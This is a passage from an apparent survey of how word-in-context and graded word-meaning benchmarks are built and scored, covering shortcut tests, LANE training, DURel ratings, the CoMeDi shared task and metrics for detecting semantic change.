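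In a word-in-context test, a cue of this kind could link a word to a topic. For example, among pairs that mention water, those for "bed" might all be labelled "different", while those for other words are split evenly between "same" and "different". Neither partial test would find this cue, because one hides the word and the other hides the sentences, and a model needs both to use it.

### Moving the target

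Liu and colleagues made AM2iCo's adversarial items by moving the target to another linked word in the same passage, such as from "Apollo" to "NASA". The new word's Wikipedia page had to share a parent category with the original's, which makes the two words close enough in topic that the surrounding text gives little help.

In Chinese, adding these items lowered BERT's context-only score from 78.2% to 66.0%. But it raised the word-only score from 49.0% to 61.6%, because a model can often distinguish names such as "Apollo" and "NASA" without any context.

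Each shortcut alone could score about 75%. About a quarter of the items are adversarial. A model that judged perfectly whether two passages were about the same thing, but ignored the target, would get nearly all of those wrong and the rest right. A model given only the words could spot the adversarial items and answer "same" to everything else. It would be right on that quarter and on the half of the dataset labelled "same".

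A score well above 75% suggests that a model combines the word with its context. Multilingual BERT scored above 75% in German, at 80.0%, but only 71.0% in Chinese. People scored 93.5% in German and 87.5% in Chinese.

BERT scored 73.7% in German, 64.7% in Chinese and 55.0% in Arabic on the adversarial items, 9 to 16 points lower than on the other items. A model that only compared passages should call most of these pairs "same" and score far below 50%, so BERT must have made some use of the target, though possibly only by detecting that two names differ.

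### LANE

Researchers can expose a shortcut by changing the test, and they can also try to train a model not to use it. In *LANE*, de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied encoders that, like XL-LEXEME, process each sentence separately, with markers around the target word. They found that a sentence's vector stayed nearly the same whichever word they marked, even though the markers were supposed to direct the model to the target.

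LANE, short for Lexical Adversarial Negative Examples, makes new "different" pairs by marking another word. It picks a random word from the first sentence and proceeds in one of two ways:

- If the original pair was "same", LANE keeps both sentences but marks the new word in the first. "Sound carries well over water" and "Many metals carry heat" use "carry" in the same sense, so LANE might mark "water" in the first sentence instead of "carries".
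- If the original pair was "different", LANE drops the second sentence and pairs the first with a copy of itself. The original target is marked in one copy and the new word in the other.

An encoder that ignores the markers gives two copies of a sentence almost the same vector, which is a serious error when the label is "different". The training loss penalises this heavily:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(20 (s_different − s_same)))

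The sum covers every combination of a "different" pair and a "same" pair in a batch, and s is the cosine similarity of a pair's two vectors. If a "same" pair has a similarity of 0.80, combining it with an ordinary "different" pair at 0.60 gives a loss of only 0.02. Combining it with a LANE pair at 0.95 gives a loss of about 3.05, and training will push the LANE pair's two vectors apart.

De Sá and colleagues found that models got stuck at a poor solution if these pairs appeared too early in training, so they started without any and then steadily raised the proportion.

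With LANE, accuracy on WiC rose from 70.5% to 72.1% for XLM-R, from 56.7% to 58.9% for ModernBERT, and from 65.5% to 66.0% for DeBERTa. Across these three encoders and five datasets, accuracy rose in 10 of the 15 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell slightly in two.

These gains are modest, and the comparison isn't quite even, because the models with LANE trained for up to 20 passes through the data and the others for 10, though De Sá and colleagues say the others had stopped improving by then. XLM-R's gain on WiC is about 22 pairs out of 1,400, which could be chance.

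It is also unclear why the scores rose. De Sá and colleagues show that the vectors moved apart and that the model's attention shifted towards the marked word, but they do not report context-only scores before and after. Every LANE pair has two different words marked, so a model could learn to reject these pairs by checking whether the words match, without learning anything about senses. LANE can also accidentally pick a near-synonym of the target and label the pair "different" when the meanings are the same.

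On XL-WiC, their multilingual model beat XL-LEXEME in 10 of 13 languages, and average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.2%. The largest gain was in German, from 84.8% to 87.1%. Most answers in the German dataset can be predicted from the word alone, so a model that gives more weight to the word might simply be better at using that shortcut.

### Masked input for prompted language models

Nobody appears to have published a WiC score for a prompted language model with the target word hidden. Zhou and colleagues varied the list of senses and the request for reasoning, but their models always saw the word. BERT scored 65% with the word hidden, but a stronger model may get more out of the same masked sentences. GPT-4o's 77.6% on WiC should therefore be compared with its own context-only score, not BERT's.

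The closest published check controls the context instead of hiding the word. In *Context and POS in Action*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 512 sentence pairs for 64 Chinese homonyms. Each word has equal numbers of pairs for every combination of similar or dissimilar contexts and same or different senses. The word *fensi*, for example, can mean vermicelli or fans. In one pair, artists complain in one sentence about *fensi* that taste bad and in the other about *fensi* that are out of control, so the sentences are nearly identical but the senses differ.

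A model that judged only how similar the sentences were would get half of these pairs right. People scored 86.9%. The best of the small open models that Xie and colleagues tested scored 68.9%, and only a few beat chance. Similar contexts helped both people and models when the sense was the same and misled them when it was different. So the better models used more than the similarity of the sentences, though these models are much weaker than today's leading ones.

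A tester who wants to hide the word can borrow most of the procedure from NLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight large language models questions with whole classes of words removed. They used the bias formula but replaced the label-only score with chance. This suits prompted models, which have no training run to learn the label frequencies from. Without nouns, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, a widely used dataset, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool strong models.

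Damaged input can also push a model towards one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this bias. The correction subtracts each answer's average score over all items from its score on the current item, then picks the answer with the highest result.

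Suppose a model scores the answers "same" and "different" on four masked pairs, and "same" scores higher by 1.8, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The model then answers "same" every time. Subtracting the average difference of 1.0 leaves 0.8, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.9, which gives two "same" answers and two "different" ones. On a balanced test, the adjusted answers more fairly reflect what the model could tell from the sentences.

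For WiC, the tester would put a blank in both sentences, state that the same word is missing from each, and ask whether it has the same meaning. Any worked examples in the prompt should have blanks too. A corrected score clearly above 50% would show that this model can get some of the answers from the sentences alone. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the model may fail only because the input is strange, as Elazar and colleagues note for trained models. The sentences should also be new, since a model that has memorised WordNet could recognise "___ the margins".

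The prompt can also ask the model to name the missing word, which would help show whether it worked the word out. If the model does well only on the pairs where it names the original word, it is probably using that word's meaning. If it does equally well on the other pairs, it is more likely relying on the topics of the sentences.

A final check keeps the question complete but replaces the target word, as the researchers did when they changed "breed" to "type". Elazar and colleagues replace one of the two texts with a random one and count how often the model's answer changes. They found that GPT-3 responded less to the swap as they added examples to the prompt, even though its accuracy rose. In a word-in-context test, a random sentence would change the topic as well as the word's meaning, so the tester should keep both sentences and replace only the target word. People would have to label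 the new pairs. Among the pairs whose label changed, the share where the model's answer changed to match would directly show how much the word affects its answers.

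## Graded judgments instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no label can't show that two meanings are close but not identical, so some researchers ask people to rate how much the meanings have in common, called their semantic proximity. Models then have to predict the ratings.

### Rating uses without a dictionary

Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009), in *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, tested whether people see word meaning as a matter of degree. Three native speakers of British English read about ten sentences for each of 34 words. For every pair of sentences containing the same word, they rated how similar the word's meaning was, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical), without using a dictionary.

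The annotators used the whole scale, whereas their ratings would have clustered at 1 and 5 if people saw meanings only as the same or different. The pattern also varied from word to word. The most common rating was 1 for "bar", 5 for "work" and 3 for "raw". A yes-or-no test that includes "raw" has to label many of those middle cases as either the same or different.

The ratings are also noisy. One pair compared the "charges" that practical thinking is only a knack with the criminal "charges" that some people had been convicted of. The three annotators rated it 2, 3 and 4. Across all pairs, the Spearman correlation between two annotators averaged 0.55, so people ranked the pairs in broadly similar ways, but a single rating is not very reliable.

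In a companion experiment, annotators rated how well each of a word's WordNet senses fitted a sentence. Two hundred of the sentences came from SemCor, whose annotators had given each of these uses exactly one sense. The new annotators gave two or more senses a rating of at least 3 in 80% of these sentences. Asking about every sense probably encourages people to find some fit, and only 28% of the sentences had two or more senses rated 5. Even so, SemCor's single labels left out a lot of overlap between senses.

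Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, repeated the work with eight annotators. They found that the similarity ratings obey the triangle inequality. If we turn the ratings into distances, the direct distance between two uses is never longer than the route through a third. This supports models that represent uses as points in space, but it doesn't mean that the uses fall into separate groups.

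### The DURel scale and the uses of "arm"

Most recent datasets use the four-point scale of the DURel (Diachronic Usage Relatedness) framework. Each point has a linguistic interpretation, and annotators can answer 0 if they cannot decide.

The examples in the table come from the workshop volume *Proceedings of CoMeDi* (Roth and Schlechtweg, eds., 2025). Each row compares a use of "arm" with its use in a sentence about a woman who "opened a vein in her little arm". The last two columns show the yes-or-no labels that result from two different cutoffs on the scale.

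| Other use of "arm" | Rating | Interpretation | Cut between 2 and 3 | Cut between 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man's arm, with a woman in reach of it | 4, identical | Same meaning | Same | Same |
| The arm of the Statue of Liberty | 3, closely related | Same category, untypical example | Same | Different |
| An arm of the sea | 2, distantly related | Polysemy | Different | Different |
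| Arms, meaning weapons | 1, unrelated | Homonymy | Different | Different |

A statue's arm is atypical because it can't lift anything, but it still belongs to the same category as a woman's arm. An arm of the sea belongs to a different category and resembles them only in shape.

Choppa and colleagues add a harder case, "the company decided to create a new arm", with sample ratings of 1, 0 and 0. They explain that "arm" here could mean a weapon or a branch of the company. An annotator who read it as a branch could justify a 2, since a branch extends from a company much as an arm extends from a body.

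The choice of cutoff between "same" and "different" affects many labels. In the English development data used in *Deep-change at CoMeDi* (Kuklin and Arefyev, 2025), about 53% of pairs are rated 4 and 16% are rated 3. A cutoff between 2 and 3 therefore labels 69% of pairs "same", compared with 53% for a cutoff between 3 and 4. A model that matched one set of labels perfectly would score 84% on the other. Kuklin and Arefyev chose the cutoff between 2 and 3 when they turned the ratings into training labels.

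A cut can also produce labels that no sense inventory could. Suppose annotators rate uses A and B at 3, B and C at 3, and A and C at 2. Subtracting each rating from 4 gives distances of 1, 1 and 2, which are consistent. But a cut between 2 and 3 labels A and B as the same sense, B and C as the same sense, and A and C as different senses. This is impossible if each use has exactly one sense, because A and C would both share B's sense.

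### CoSimLex compares two different words

The SemEval-2020 competition included a graded task built on a dataset called CoSimLex. Each item is a pair of different words that appear together in two contexts. Annotators rate how similar the words are in each context, and systems predict how the similarity changes.

In an invented example, people might rate the similarity of "bank" and "coast" as 6 out of 10 in a passage about rivers and 2 in one about seaside hotels and their lenders, a change of −4. A static embedding always predicts a change of zero, so CoSimLex, much like WiC, has a safeguard against rewarding models that ignore context.

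But a change in the similarity between two words doesn't show which word changed its meaning, or whether either did. A passage about rivers might make readers notice what banks and coasts have in common even if both words keep their usual senses. Comparing "bank" with itself in two sentences tests one word's meaning directly. The two tasks therefore measure different kinds of sensitivity to context, and a score on one can't replace a score on the other.

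The organisers scored predictions by correlation with the human ratings, combining the Pearson and Spearman coefficients. The best English system scored 0.73 and people scored 0.77, according to Roth and Schlechtweg's volume. Correlation ignores the units of the scale, so a system could score well even if none of its ratings were close to the human ones.

### Predicting the median rating

In *CoMeDi Shared Task*, Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues (2025) wanted systems to reproduce the ratings themselves. They gave competing teams pairs of uses of the same word in seven languages, mostly from datasets built to study changes in word meaning. In the first of two tasks, systems had to predict the annotators' median rating, a whole number from 1 to 4.

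Scoring used the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises a prediction of 1 more than a prediction of 3 when the median is 4. The table gives averages over the seven languages for this task and the second, which concerned disagreement between annotators. The GRASP team came second in both tasks.

| System | Median rating, alpha | Disagreement, Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated upper bound | 0.95 | 0.18, five languages only |
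| Kuklin and Arefyev | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| GRASP | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Baseline using XL-LEXEME | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Baseline using plain XLM-R | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both baselines for the median task use cosine thresholds. XL-LEXEME, which had already been trained on word-in-context pairs, beat every team except the winner. Plain XLM-R had the common problem of vectors crowding together. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) found in *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task* that nearly all its similarities fell between about 0.95 and 1, and that the ranges for the four ratings overlapped heavily.

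Kuklin and Arefyev also started with a model trained on yes-or-no pairs. They split its probability of "same" into four bands, with thresholds tuned for each language. This worked better than training the model to choose among the four ratings, an approach that scored an alpha of 0.57.

The winning team had unknowingly trained its system on some of the Spanish test data. The leak probably doesn't explain the team's lead, because a version trained without that data later scored the same 0.66.

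One of their later results casts doubt on how much the task tests fine gradations. A yes-or-no model that could answer only 1 or 4, never the two middle ratings, and had no training on the competition's data reached an average alpha of 0.62, which would have put it second.

Loke, Schlechtweg and Zhao (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in *ABDN-NLP at CoMeDi Shared Task*. It scored 0.39 with no examples and 0.40 with 20 examples spread evenly over the four ratings. When they chose the 20 examples to match how common each rating was, the score rose to 0.50. Some of that gain may come from the model learning which ratings are most common.

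The prompt also told the model to ignore "metaphorical similarity". But an arm of the sea is rated 2 instead of 1 because it resembles a human arm, so a model that followed the instruction closely could lose points.

### The pairs that the median task leaves out

Before the competition, Schlechtweg and colleagues removed three kinds of pairs from the median task:

- pairs that any annotator had marked "cannot decide"
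- pairs on which any two annotators differed by more than one point
- pairs whose median was not a whole number.

The last rule drops a pair that two annotators rate 3 and 4, because the median is 3.5. A pair with only two ratings therefore stays in only if the ratings are identical. English pairs had at least two ratings each and 2.3 on average, so at least two-thirds of them had exactly two.

About 71,000 pairs remained, compared with 121,000 in the disagreement task, which kept the disputed pairs. The median scores therefore cover only the easier 59% or so of the data. The "charge" pair, rated 2, 3 and 4, would not have qualified.

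The filter also inflates the upper bound of 0.95. Schlechtweg and colleagues estimated this bound by measuring how well each annotator's ratings matched the median of the others' on the remaining pairs. In Chinese, where every pair had two ratings, the bound is 1.00 because the filter had removed every disagreement. Agreement in the original Chinese dataset was only 0.60. The gap between 0.66 and 0.95 is real for the filtered pairs, but it is weak evidence of how far models are from people on ordinary ones.

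The small number of target words is another limit, as it was for SenWiCh. The English test set has 2,444 pairs but only ten target words, and the Chinese test set has only eight.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Accuracy counts only exact matches, Spearman correlation measures only order, and alpha accounts for the size of each mistake. Suppose six pairs have median ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and three systems answer as follows.

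| System | Answers | Accuracy | Spearman | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 83% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 67% | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Each system scores best on one measure. A makes only one mistake, but it is the largest possible. B gets the order exactly right but every rating wrong. C makes two small mistakes.

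Alpha compares the disagreement between answers and labels with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the ordinal version, the size of a mistake depends on how common the ratings are. The distance between two ratings is the square of the number of labels and answers from one rating to the other, with those at the two end ratings counted at half weight. For system A, the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 occur 1, 4, 4 and 3 times, so the distance between 1 and 4 is (0.5 + 4 + 4 + 1.5)², or 100, while the distance between 3 and 4 is (2 + 1.5)², or 12.25.

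Mistakes that involve a very common rating therefore lower alpha more. Kuklin and Arefyev saw this in the Chinese development data, where 82% of pairs have a rating of 4. Their model had learned to answer 4 almost every time, and all its mistakes involved that rating. When they removed the Chinese pairs from its training data, accuracy on Chinese rose only from 88% to 90%, but alpha went from 0.48 to 0.71. The new model had almost stopped giving a 4 to pairs rated 1.

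On the Norwegian data, the ranking of the same two models depended on the measure. The original had higher accuracy (84% against 83%) but lower alpha (0.61 against 0.63), though both differences are small.

Alpha is a better measure than a rank correlation when the actual ratings matter, and it is best reported with accuracy and the share of each rating. A rank correlation is enough if the goal is only to find the pairs whose meanings differ most.

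### Predicting how much people disagree

The second CoMeDi task treats disagreement as something to predict. For each pair, Schlechtweg and colleagues took the average absolute difference between annotators:

D = (sum of |j₁ − j₂| over all pairs of annotators) / (number of pairs of annotators)

Suppose three annotators compare the arm of the sea with the woman's arm and give ratings of 2, 3 and 2. The differences between each pair of ratings are 1, 0 and 1, so their mean, D, is 2/3. Ratings of 3, 4 and 4 also give 2/3, although their median is 4 instead of 2. Systems had to rank pairs from least to most disputed and were scored by Spearman correlation.

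The teams predicted disagreement poorly. The best average score was 0.23, and no team scored above 0.08 on English. Kuklin and Arefyev won by training a model on each annotator's rating separately, so that it gave a probability to each of the four possible ratings, and using the spread of those probabilities to predict disagreement. A later version, which also learned from pairs with fewer than four ratings, reached 0.31.

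Part of the difficulty is that D's maximum depends on the number of annotators, and systems weren't told how many people had rated each pair. D can reach 3 with two annotators but only 2 with three, because the third rating must be close to at least one of the others. In Chinese, every pair had two annotators, which may help explain why GRASP reached 0.54 there.

Choppa and colleagues estimated an upper bound of 0.18 by holding out two annotators and checking how well the difference between their judgments tracked the disagreement among the rest. This requires at least four annotators, which ruled out Chinese and Norwegian. On the other five languages, the winning system averaged 0.20, so the estimate is not a true limit. The difference between two people's judgments is a very noisy guide to how disputed a pair is, and a model that has learned from thousands of pairs can do better.

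### Predicting "cannot decide"

Choppa and colleagues also tried to predict which pairs people would be unable to rate. They called a pair noisy if more annotators answered 0 than gave a rating, and clean if nobody answered 0. They dropped the other pairs. The pair with the company's new "arm" counts as noisy because one annotator answered 1 and two answered 0.

Annotators often answered 0 because the text was damaged or they lacked background knowledge. In one pair of old texts, "generally" was split into "gene" and "rally". Two annotators answered 0, one gave a 1, and one gave a 4, apparently after working out the intended word. With two zeros and two ratings, the pair fits neither category of the noise task and is excluded from it. The disagreement task ignores zeros, so the pair gets the highest possible score of 3, although the disagreement came from a printing fault rather than the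 word's meaning.

Noisy pairs are rare, so Choppa and colleagues left out Chinese and Russian, which had almost none, and balanced the two categories in the other five languages. A simple classifier reached 59% accuracy on the test set with XLM-R's vectors and 58% with XL-LEXEME's, compared with 50% for guessing. XL-LEXEME's training made it much better at predicting ratings but gave it no advantage here, perhaps because that training focuses on a word's sense rather than on whether the sentence is readable.

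## Using pair judgments to measure meaning change

Most of the rated pairs in the CoMeDi competition came from research on how words change meaning. In texts from the 1850s, "cell" can mean a small room or a unit of living tissue, and in recent texts it often means a phone. People comparing old uses of "cell" with new ones should therefore give lower ratings than they would for a word that has kept its meaning.

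Lexical semantic change detection uses pair judgments to measure how much a word's meaning has changed. The researcher samples uses of the word from two periods, pairs early uses with late ones, judges how far apart in meaning each pair is, and averages these distances. Doing this for many words allows the researcher to rank them from least to most changed. Each word's score averages many judgments, so the ranking can be right even if a large share of the judgments are wrong.

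### From ratings to usage graphs

The most influential test is *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition with data in English, German, Latin and Swedish. The English part compares American texts from 1810–1860 with those from 1960–2010 and has 37 target words. Some had changed meaning according to dictionaries, and the rest are stable words of similar frequency.

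For each English, German and Swedish word, the organisers sampled up to 100 uses from each period. Two hundred uses form 19,900 possible pairs, so annotators rated only some of them, using the four-point DURel scale. Even so, the project took about 100,000 ratings and 1,000 hours of work.

The ratings form a diachronic word usage graph. Each point is one use of the word, and each line between two points is labeled with the median rating for that pair. A program then sorts the points into clusters, which serve as the word's senses, so nobody has to list the senses first.

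The program subtracts 2.5 from every rating, which makes 3 and 4 positive and 1 and 2 negative. It then looks for the clusters with the lowest total penalty, which increases with each positive line between clusters and each negative line inside one.

Suppose annotators rate uses A and B at 4, B and C at 4, but A and C at 2. The adjusted values are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Keeping all three uses together gives a penalty of 0.5, while separating A from the other two gives a penalty of 1.5, so the program treats all three as one sense.

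### Graded change and gained or lost senses

Once every use has a cluster, the organisers can count how often each sense occurs in each period. In their example for "cell", the room sense falls from 12 uses to 4, the biological sense falls from 18 to 11, and the phone sense rises from 0 to 18. Graded change measures how far the shares of the senses have moved:

G(w) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ) )

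Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of sense i in the early and late periods, and mᵢ is their average. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the periods have no sense in common. For "cell" it is about 0.60.

Participants in the competition also had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense. In English, German and Swedish, a word counted as changed if one of its senses had at most two uses in one period and at least five in the other.

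The two definitions can give different results. The German word *Eintagsfliege* (a mayfly, or something short-lived) kept both its main senses, but one went from 12 uses to 85 and the other from 45 to 6. Its graded change is high, at 0.66, but it is classed as unchanged. The Swedish word *ledning* gained a sense with 14 uses, so it is classed as changed, but its main sense still dominates and its graded change is only 0.34. A dictionary editor would care more about *ledning*. Systems that did well on one task often did poorly on the other, and the correlation between their ranks on the two tasks was only 0.22.

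Both kinds of gold score depend on the clustering as well as the ratings. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) argue that the German word *Seminar* shifted in meaning from a university department to the courses it teaches, although its official label is "no change" and it ranks only 39th of 48 for graded change. They also found uses of the wrong word, such as "landing" in a sentence about sailing round an island, which the English data count as a use of the noun "land".

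### From a model's distances to a change score

A model can replace the annotators, and most researchers then skip the clusters. The usual measure is average pairwise distance (APD), the mean cosine distance over all pairs of an early use a and a late use b:

APD = (1 / (n₁ n₂)) Σ d(a, b)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of early and late uses. A cheaper alternative, prototype distance, first averages the vectors within each period and then compares the two averages.

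Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, propose matching early and late uses of a word one to one. Their measure, SAMD, takes equal numbers of each, pairs the early and late use that are closest, removes them, and repeats until none are left. The score is the average distance within these pairs.

The choice between APD and SAMD matters even if the model makes no mistakes. The table shows what each would give for an invented word with two equally common senses in both periods, if every same-sense pair had a distance of 0 and every different-sense pair a distance of 1.

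| Word | Sense gained or lost | Graded change | APD | SAMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented word | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *ledning* | Yes | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| "cell" | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| *Eintagsfliege* | No | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

APD ranks the invented word above *ledning*, although the invented word hasn't changed. Half of its cross-period pairs contrast two senses, as do half of the pairs within each period. A high APD can therefore reflect several meanings rather than a change in meaning. Subtracting the average distance within the periods would correct this, and SAMD avoids it by pairing each early use with a late use in the same sense.

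This weakness is harder to see in the SemEval data. In English, German and Swedish, a word's graded change correlates at 0.72 to 0.75 with its number of senses, counted in the period when it had fewer. Someone who knew only these sense counts could rank the words by change fairly well without measuring it.

Goworek and Dubossarsky used XL-LEXEME, the encoder that Cassotti and colleagues trained on word-in-context pairs, and got an average rank correlation of 0.635 with APD and 0.643 with prototype distance. They got 0.694 with SAMD after compressing the vectors to the few directions in which the vectors varied most. That was the best of 16 combinations of measure and vector type, so some of the gain may be luck. Still, a gain of about 0.06 over APD with the same encoder shows that a change score doesn't depend on the encoder alone.

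### How well models rank words

Training on word-in-context pairs makes encoders much better at measuring meaning change. In *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, Periti and Tahmasebi (2024) tested four encoders on eight languages under the same conditions. With APD, XL-LEXEME, which was trained on such pairs, averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the gold ranking, compared with 0.45 for BERT and 0.32 for plain XLM-R.

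For English, XL-LEXEME scored 0.886 in Periti and Tahmasebi's comparison, but *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) lists it at 0.757. Periti and Tahmasebi used the same sentences that the annotators had rated, which makes the task easier. Versions of the English benchmark also differ in their number of words. Even 0.757 is far above 0.436, the best English score among the 2020 teams that described their systems.

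These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only a few dozen words. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on 37 words has a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.71. By the same method, the interval for 0.757 is about 0.57 to 0.87. XL-LEXEME's lead over plain XLM-R is too large and too consistent across languages to be chance, but a gap of 0.02 between two models on one language is little evidence that one is better.

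Periti and Tahmasebi also scored each model on single pairs by correlating its similarity scores with people's ratings. They then built usage graphs from the model's judgments, clustered them the same way as the annotators' graphs, and ranked the words by graded change. The averages in the last two columns cover seven languages.

| Model | English pairs | English ranking | Chinese pairs | Chinese ranking | Average, pairs | Average, ranking |
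| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| XLM-R | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |

On average, the models that were better at judging pairs were also better at ranking words. In Chinese, however, BERT was clearly worse than XL-LEXEME at judging pairs but better at ranking words.

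A model can also rank words well without finding the right senses. Periti and Tahmasebi compared the models' clusters with the annotators' using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for random ones. In English, XL-LEXEME scored 0.27 and GPT-4 0.34. Both models could identify fairly well which words had changed, but their clusters would be a poor guide to which meaning a word had gained.

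### Prompted models as judges

In English, GPT-4 did about as well as XL-LEXEME. It was slightly worse at judging pairs and slightly better at ranking words by how much their meaning had changed. Periti and Tahmasebi didn't test it on other languages because of the cost. With 100 uses of a word from each period, asking about every pair across the two periods would take 10,000 prompts per word, or 370,000 for the 37 English words.

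Newer results favour prompted models somewhat more. In *Can Large Language Models compete with specialized models in Lexical Semantic Change*, Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Márquez and colleagues tested Mixtral and two versions of Llama in 2025, using prompts that a program had optimised. In English, prompted models beat the specialised ones at both ranking words and judging pairs. The researchers don't claim the same for Spanish, the other language they tested.

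Many researchers combine generative models with encoders. According to *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a review of the field, a generative model may write example sentences or definitions while an encoder still measures the change in meaning.

*Lexical Semantic Change Annotation with Large Language Models* (Hagen, 2025) examines the mistakes that prompted models make on single pairs. Hagen had five models rate 20 random samples of 30 pairs each, drawn from a set of 1,318 pairs. The pairs cover 22 German words, in uses mostly from the 19th century. Llama 3.3 did about as well as GPT-4o, while the small Phi-3 did worse than always choosing the most common rating would have.

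The models gave too much weight to differences in topic. They rated the uses of *englisch* in "English disease" and "English fleet" as only distantly related because one phrase is medical and the other military, although both refer to England. Hagen then added extracts from a 1905 encyclopedia to the prompts, which helped Phi-3 slightly but made Llama worse. Of the 49 new mistakes where the rating was too high, 22 came from three words, *feine*, *flott* and *packen*.

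This clustering of errors matters more for a ranking than their total number does.

### Why the two scores can part

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer for every cross-period pair, and a word's change score is the share of pairs it calls "different". Let D be the true share of different-sense pairs, H the share of those that the model calls "different", and F the share of same-sense pairs that it wrongly calls "different" (its false-alarm rate). Then:

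score = D·H + (1 − D)·F = F + D(H − F)

Suppose 20% of one word's pairs are different and 30% of another's are, and a model has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 for both words. The first word scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the second scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Both scores are too high and one answer in five is wrong, but the words are in the right order. A larger D always gives a larger score as long as H is larger than F and neither varies from word to word.

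Now suppose the false-alarm rate for the first word is 0.35, perhaps because its uses cover many subjects, as those of *englisch* do. Its score becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.44, which reverses the ranking, as would any rate above 0.275.

A model can even be more accurate on pairs and still rank the words wrongly. The model in the last row of the table detects 90% of different pairs, but its false-alarm rate is 0.25 for the first word and 0.10 for the second. Accuracy is the average for the two words.

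| Model's errors | First word's score | Second word's score | Order | Accuracy on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rates for both words | 0.32 | 0.38 | Right | 80% |
| More false alarms for the first word | 0.44 | 0.38 | Wrong | 74% |
| Fewer errors overall, but uneven | 0.38 | 0.34 | Wrong | 84% |

Judging more pairs reduces random variation in each score but doesn't correct uneven errors. A word with too many false alarms keeps its inflated score however many pairs the model judges. Low accuracy also makes the ranking less reliable, even when error rates are the same for both words. If H were 0.55 and F were 0.45 for each, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.48, in the right order but so close that sampling error could easily reverse them.

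A high rank correlation therefore shows that a model's errors are similar enough across words to leave most of the ranking intact. The model can still misjudge any single pair, so a high correlation doesn't justify using it to pick out the sentences where a new sense appears. High accuracy on pairs makes a good ranking more likely, but only if the errors don't fall mainly on a few words. To check this, a tester needs H and F for each target word, and WiC has too few test pairs per word to estimate them.

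Some systematic errors don't change a ranking. In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's, but it consistently rated same-sense pairs too low and different-sense pairs too high. If it does this to the same degree for every word, the words' change scores will be closer together but in the same order.

Uneven errors become a bigger problem when the words aren't chosen in advance. *LSCDiscovery* (2022), a competition on Spanish, had systems rank all the words shared by two periods, which is closer to what a dictionary maker needs. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study in which many of the top-ranked words in such a search had changed in the topics they were used for, not in meaning. This would happen if the false-alarm rate were higher for words used across a wider range of topics.

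### Does training on many languages help?

XL-LEXEME was trained on pairs in many languages, and it also ranks words well in languages for which it had no training pairs. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) tested whether the variety of training languages explains this kind of benefit. Across 28 languages, they found that the amount and make-up of the training data, and the way the tests were run, explained the apparent benefit better.

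They trained encoders the same way as XL-LEXEME, on one language or on many. The multilingual version had 122,400 training pairs and the English-only version had 15,100, so they trained both again on 8,750 pairs to remove this difference. The table gives average accuracy over the languages in each test for models built on XLM-R, calculated from their results.

| Training data | MCL-WiC, all pairs | MCL-WiC, 8,750 pairs | XL-WiC, all pairs | XL-WiC, 8,750 pairs |
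| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many languages | 84.6% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 69.2% |
| English only | 85.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% |

With all the data, the multilingual model led by more than 5 points on XL-WiC. With equal amounts of data, it led by 1 point on XL-WiC and trailed by 5 points on MCL-WiC.

The comparison was still uneven, because the multilingual model had trained on all the languages in these tests and the English model on only one of them. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore trained more multilingual models, again on 8,750 pairs, each leaving out the language it would be tested on. In each of six tests in German, French, Hindi and Chinese, the English-only model scored 0.1 to 5.1 points higher.

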